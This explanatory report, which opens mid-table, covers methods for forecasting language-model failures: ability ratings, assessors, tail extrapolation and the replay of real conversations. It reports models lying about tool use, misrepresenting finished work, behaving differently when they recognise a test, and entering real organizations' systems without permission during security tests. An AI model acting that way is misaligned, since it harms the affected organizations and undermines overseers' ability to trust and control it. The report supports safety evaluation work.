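| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.839, 0.011 | 0.810, 0.022 | 0.747, 0.037 |
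| Full text (Llama) | 0.840, 0.043 | 0.788, 0.075 | 0.692, 0.121 |
| Word vectors | 0.805, 0.032 | 0.740, 0.047 | 0.480, 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the full text did, but they were much better calibrated. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the word vectors did worse than chance, probably because the forest had learned which words went with which benchmark.

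These averages hide a large difference between models. The next table shows the AUC for five of the strongest.

| Model | Accuracy | Familiar tasks: ratings | Familiar tasks: text | New benchmarks: ratings | New benchmarks: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.818 | 0.712 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75% | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.703 | 0.696 |
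| o1-mini | 77% | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.728 | 0.684 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.848 | 0.710 | 0.704 |

On new benchmarks, the ratings outperformed the text by about 0.1 for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but by less than 0.01 for o1. The last three models in the table reason at length before answering, as leading models now do, so the small margins are more relevant today. The ratings kept a clearer advantage in calibration. For o1 on new benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.015 with the ratings and 0.095 with the text.

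With an AUC of 0.71, a user has to check many right answers to find most of the wrong ones. o1 would get about 16 of 100 questions wrong. If the forecasts follow the usual bell curves, a user who wanted to catch 13 of those errors would also have to check about 45 of the 84 right answers. Good calibration still helps a manager estimate how many answers in a batch will be wrong.

In its summary *ADeLe*, Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the method, reports about 88% "accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will do on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUC of 0.88 for forecasts of GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell to 0.83.

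### How much the 18 scales add

A much simpler method is to ask GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues trained random forests on that rating alone too. These forests had an average AUC of 0.729 on familiar tasks, 0.704 on new tasks and 0.699 on new benchmarks. The 18 scales were clearly better on familiar tasks, but their lead on new benchmarks was only about 0.05. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the single rating did slightly better than the 18 scales (0.710 against 0.703). The single rating was less well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an average error of 0.090.

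Most of the benefit came from a few of the scales. A predictor using only unguessability and five ratings (formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and calibrating knowns and unknowns) had an AUC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with all 19 numbers. The full set is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting them.

Predictions based only on atypicality, volume and unguessability had an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. Much of the predictability on familiar tasks therefore came from how common, long or guessable the questions were. The researchers take this as a criticism of the benchmarks, which are supposed to measure abilities.

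Part of the ratings' advantage over the text also comes from using GPT-4o to produce them, since it is a far stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama that worked from the text. In the supplement, the researchers repeated the ratings with a version of the same Llama, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
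| Ratings by small Llama | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| Small Llama trained on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

When the same small Llama model produced the ratings and read the text, the ratings had a lower AUC than the text on familiar and new tasks, but a slightly higher one on new benchmarks. The ratings' better calibration did not depend on the stronger reader. On new benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.042 with the small Llama's ratings and 0.121 with the text.

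### Do the scales just measure human difficulty?

The scales come largely from psychology, and their levels depend on how many people could answer a question. The forecasts could therefore rest on the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI systems.

The assessor avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it learns from each LLM's own results. If an LLM does arithmetic equally well at every level, the random forest will give the arithmetic rating little weight. Zhou and colleagues also left out human abilities that mean little for machines, such as processing speed. They argue that human ratings are not a gold standard and that the scales should be judged partly by how well they predict.

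A useless scale need not affect a random forest's forecasts, but a missing one can limit them, because two questions with the same 19 ratings get the same forecast even if they differ in ways the scales don't measure. On Google's exam of easy questions, most models failed the same one of four spatial puzzles that shared the same logic. If the scales had covered pictures, raters would probably have given all four puzzles nearly identical ratings. The scales may work better for shift ciphers, because a rater could rate the rare shifts higher for atypicality.

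### Can one model rate questions for another?

GPT-4o rated the questions and also answered them, and it was the LLM whose success was easiest to predict. Its ratings might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama do the rating. GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict on familiar tasks, and with DeepSeek-V3's ratings the AUC for predicting its success was 0.876, almost as high as before. GPT-4o's disagreements with human raters were also barely correlated with its wrong answers (−0.06 on average). This evidence is weaker, because the correlations for individual scales, each based on about 50 questions, ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

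The researchers' data cleaning may also have helped. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the answers, then dropped about 12% of the questions because the two graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answer. This removed questions on which GPT-4o's results were doubtful, but not necessarily questions on which another LLM's results were doubtful.

### Long tasks and newer models

All 16,108 questions are in text and have one answer that a program can check. The researchers excluded tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones. They acknowledge that the scales don't cover pictures or robots, and that few of the benchmarks involve the kind of interaction an agent needs.

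New scales alone would not be enough to extend the method to agents. A person can rate a question before a model answers it, but an agent's later steps depend on its earlier choices. For example, an agent booking a trip may pick a flight with a tight connection and then have to rebook, which was not part of the request. Task ratings also can't predict which runs of an inconsistent agent will fail.

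The strongest model tested was o1 from December 2024. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so their results showed little about the limits of their abilities. Zhou and colleagues think the forecasts for these models were weaker mainly because the benchmarks had too few very hard questions and did not cover some combinations of demands. They propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10. Microsoft lists GPT-5 among the models that gain from reasoning but gives no figures for how well the method forecasts GPT-5's errors.

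Harder questions would help only with errors on hard questions, but current models may also fail on tasks that would get low ratings on every scale, such as counting coffee mugs.

Other researchers have reused the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, so that testing a model costs less. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on them to study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

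### Forecasting a score from a description

Using ADeLe requires running the model once on thousands of questions, though a reduced set of 6,179 gives nearly the same profiles. Each new question then needs 18 requests to an LLM, which may cost more than asking the model the question and checking its answer.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies forecasts in which an LLM reads a description of a benchmark and of how the test will be run, then predicts a given model's score. The forecast can be made without running the model on the benchmark, and even before the questions are written, so a team could use it to decide whether a planned test would be too easy to be worth building.

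The result is a single number for the whole benchmark, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. ADeLe can forecast success on individual questions as well as the overall score, because averaging an assessor's forecasts for the questions gives a forecast of the score.

An LLM that forecasts scores may also have memorized published results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests for this by having an LLM estimate a model's missing score from some of that model's known scores and the scores of five similar models. The LLM is given the real names of the models and benchmarks in one version, and labels such as "Benchmark A" in the other, so that it has to work from the numbers. If an LLM does much better with the real names, its forecasts probably depend on what it learned about those models and benchmarks in training, and would be less reliable for new ones.

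### Asking a model which questions it will miss

The easiest forecast would come from the model itself, if it could tell in advance which questions it would get wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, studied how well more than 20 models judge difficulty in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. Models that were good at answering the questions were often worse at estimating how hard students would find them, even when the researchers told them to imagine a student of a certain level. The models were also poor at predicting their own failures.

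A single difficulty rating did better in the ADeLe study, where GPT-4o's ratings predicted its own success on familiar tasks with an AUC of 0.768. The ADeLe questions range from everyday facts to olympiad proofs, and easy questions are easier to tell from hard ones over such a wide range. In Akimitsu's economics test, where all the problems were at graduate level, models' ratings were only weakly related to their success.

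But GPT-4o's ratings predicted Llama-3.1-405B's success just as well, with an AUC of 0.766. The ratings seem to reflect how hard a question is for large models in general, rather than special knowledge of GPT-4o's own weaknesses. An outside assessor can learn those weaknesses from past results, and for GPT-4o, the assessor with all 18 ratings reached an AUC of 0.882.

Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies that also support using outside assessors. In one, covering more than 100 tasks, an assessor predicted LLMs' success better than the LLMs' own confidence did. In another, a small LLM rejected nearly half of the questions a larger one would have failed, without seeing the larger one's answers.

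### Scoring a model together with its assessor

If an assessor can screen out errors, the most accurate model is not always the best choice. Suppose a hospital will accept a system only if at most 5% of the answers it uses are wrong. Model A is right 90% of the time, but no assessor can predict which of its answers are wrong. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its assessor passes 78 of every 100 questions, of which B gets 75 right and 3 wrong. About 4% of the answers used from B are wrong, so the hospital can accept B but not A.

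| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Error rate among answers that pass | 10% | 3.8% |
| Questions the hospital can use it for | 0 | 78 |

Rejecting some of A's answers doesn't help, because 10% of the rest will still be wrong. The hospital should choose B and give the other 22 questions to its staff.

*PredictaBoard* (2025) applies this idea to testing by scoring an LLM and an assessor as a pair. The assessor must make its forecast before the LLM receives the question. PredictaBoard supplies question-by-question results for leading LLMs, so researchers don't have to run every LLM themselves. It also includes some simple assessors for comparison, and it tests forecasts on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

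A team can raise its pair's score by using a better assessor, using an LLM whose errors are easier to predict, or developing the two together. Ordinary benchmarks don't reward developers for making errors more predictable. On a leaderboard that ranked pairs, a developer could gain by training a model to fail in more predictable ways, even if it failed just as often.

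## Estimating rare failures from small tests

An assessor learns from a model's past failures, so it can't learn much about a kind of failure that no test has produced. Such failures still matter, because when millions of people use the model, something that happens once in 100,000 answers will happen many times a day. The two main ways for developers to estimate these rates before release are to extrapolate the pattern in a small test to a much larger number of uses, and to replay real conversations to the new model.

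### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of its independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. More generally, the *rule of three* states that after *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

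Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures. That is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the clean test is also consistent with a true rate of zero. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

Counting passes and failures also loses information. Models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so two questions that both got a safe answer may have very different failure rates, such as one in 100 and one in a billion.

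### The worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this hidden difference to make forecasts. (This is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the Jones who studied trust in advisers.) The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. A developer can estimate it by asking the same query many times. If the behaviour is producing one exact piece of text, the developer can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

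Most of the risk often comes from a few queries. If one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest have a probability of practically zero, a test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. A million uses would include about 100 of them and lead to about 50 failures. Jones and colleagues try to predict how fast the highest elicitation probability among the queries sent rises as use grows.

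They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

The values of *a* and *b* come from fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

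ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). (The paper's printed version has the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

The straight line comes from the statistics of extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and the straight line holds for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but this remains an assumption.

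As a simplified example, take a test with 1,000 queries and use two points instead of ten. The highest elicitation probability in the test is about 1 in 3,000, which represents the worst query in 1,000. The tenth highest is about 1 in 9 million, which represents the worst query in 100. These two points give a = −3.32 and b = −13.8.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability |
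|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.77 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.08 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.39 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.69 | 13.5% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.00 | 36.8% |

If each query had been answered only once, this test would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet the forecast is that someone who sends 100,000 such queries will find one that works on about one in seven attempts.

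The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 3,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 5%. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but ten is still a small sample.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked those forecasts against much larger samples. The simpler baseline method fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test, so ordinary queries influence it as much as extreme ones. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

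| Forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The tail method is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is still large. Its typical error for the worst query fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000. The bell curve's error fell only from about 260 to 210, because extra ordinary queries provide little information about the extremes.

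The errors look much smaller in percentage points, averaging under 2 for the worst query, because most of the probabilities were tiny. This was partly because the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence, while a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was then 17 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5, which a developer could plan around.

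The third row of the table matters because many small risks add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

The method also tends to forecast too much risk. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. The bias may be bigger than that comparison suggests. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability that one query in *n* exceeds would underestimate the worst of *n* queries 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of them exceeds it. Forecasting too much risk is safer than forecasting too little, but it may lead a developer to hold back a model unnecessarily.

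In another experiment, models with different standing instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When the bad choice had a probability of 50% or less under every instruction in the test, the tail method's average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The tail method's advantage was much smaller here than on the dangerous requests.

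These checks covered at most 500,000 uses, and popular models get billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but they could not check. The method also needs good estimates of small probabilities, which take many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from an altered model that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* instead concentrates sampling on the small set of inputs that causes most failures.

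### Replaying real conversations

A model generated the queries in those experiments, and people may ask for things differently. OpenAI has records of real conversations, and in December 2025 its researchers described using them to anticipate misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, later compared such forecasts with what happened after release.

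The researchers take a conversation between a user and the current model, remove identifying details and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as harassment or lying about using a tool. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast. After release, the same checks on real conversations give the observed rate. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

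The most careful test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers finalized their forecasts after its release but before looking at the observed rates. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies, with rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, for comparison.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
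| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. The forecast for lying about tools was very good, and nobody could have derived it from the old rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was for a large drop, but the rate more than tripled.

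Successive models often behave alike, however, so assuming that nothing will change also works well. The replay beat this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these changes, but nobody can pick them out before release, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the assumption of no change was wrong by at least that factor.

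The researchers also compared the replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For large changes in disallowed content, the replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses were in the extremism category, where they found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When small changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16. There are few cases, but this is reasonable evidence that ordinary conversations give better forecasts than prompts chosen for their difficulty.

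Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of traditional tests. If models behave better when they notice a test, failure rates forecast from traditional tests could be too low.

OpenAI has since published forecasts with its model releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the company's rules on harassment, before counting other safeguards. It also warned that these estimates sometimes have significant biases.

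Outside researchers can't normally see users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimates are still useful to an outside auditor for behaviours that are fairly common. A sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 replies.

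The replay is of little use for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the lower limit in its experiments. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for this. They cite Jones and colleagues' paper among the work that could help, but they did not test the two methods together.

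### When future use differs from the sample

Both methods assume that future use will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues state this as a condition of their forecasts, which they test only on larger numbers of queries, not on different kinds. But someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics after a refusal, and ordinary users will try new things when a model becomes more capable.

A bigger sample of current uses doesn't help predict failures in new kinds of use. Suppose a model never fails in its current uses, but 1% of next year's uses will be of a new kind in which it fails 5% of the time. It will then fail 500 times per million uses next year, but even a forecast based on every conversation from this year would be zero failures.

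So far, changes in what people ask seem to have caused less error in OpenAI's forecasts than imperfect copying of the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. A perfect replay should have reproduced the observed rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. But the releases were only months apart and had similar uses, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't show the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

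OpenAI encountered such a change in 2026. The internal model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed, according to an OpenAI statement quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and concluded that evaluations should match real use in both the kind and the length of tasks. Short conversations with earlier models would have been a poor sample for forecasting what this one did after many hours of work.

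### A fault outside the model

The conditions of a test can also differ from what its designers intended. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems without permission during security tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a set-up error in an outside partner's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

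Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as planned, but it also attributes them partly to the models' behaviour. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and kept pursuing their task when this could do harm. Checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

How rare the failure looks depends on which records are counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents, which the company found in six of the roughly 141,000 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Anthropic later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same three incidents and a fourth, for a total of seven runs, or about one in 69 million records.

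Both counts include runs without the fault, so neither figure is the chance that a model misbehaves once the fault is present. The overall rate is the share of runs with the fault multiplied by that chance. If one run in 1,000 had the fault and models misbehaved in 4% of those, the overall rate would be 4 in 100,000. A developer who tested only in a properly isolated environment would never see such a failure, even in a million runs, and the rule of three would give a reassuringly low upper limit that applied only to properly isolated environments.

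The incidents show how the assumption shared by both forecasting methods can fail, but not how well the methods would have done, because nobody had used either one on these tests. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits, so a forecast from its earlier tests would have had no examples of that situation.

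After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with similar conditions. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The program running the exercise actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages, like Bloom's results, aren't rates for ordinary use. Whenever the models caused severe harm, they also treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct this time.
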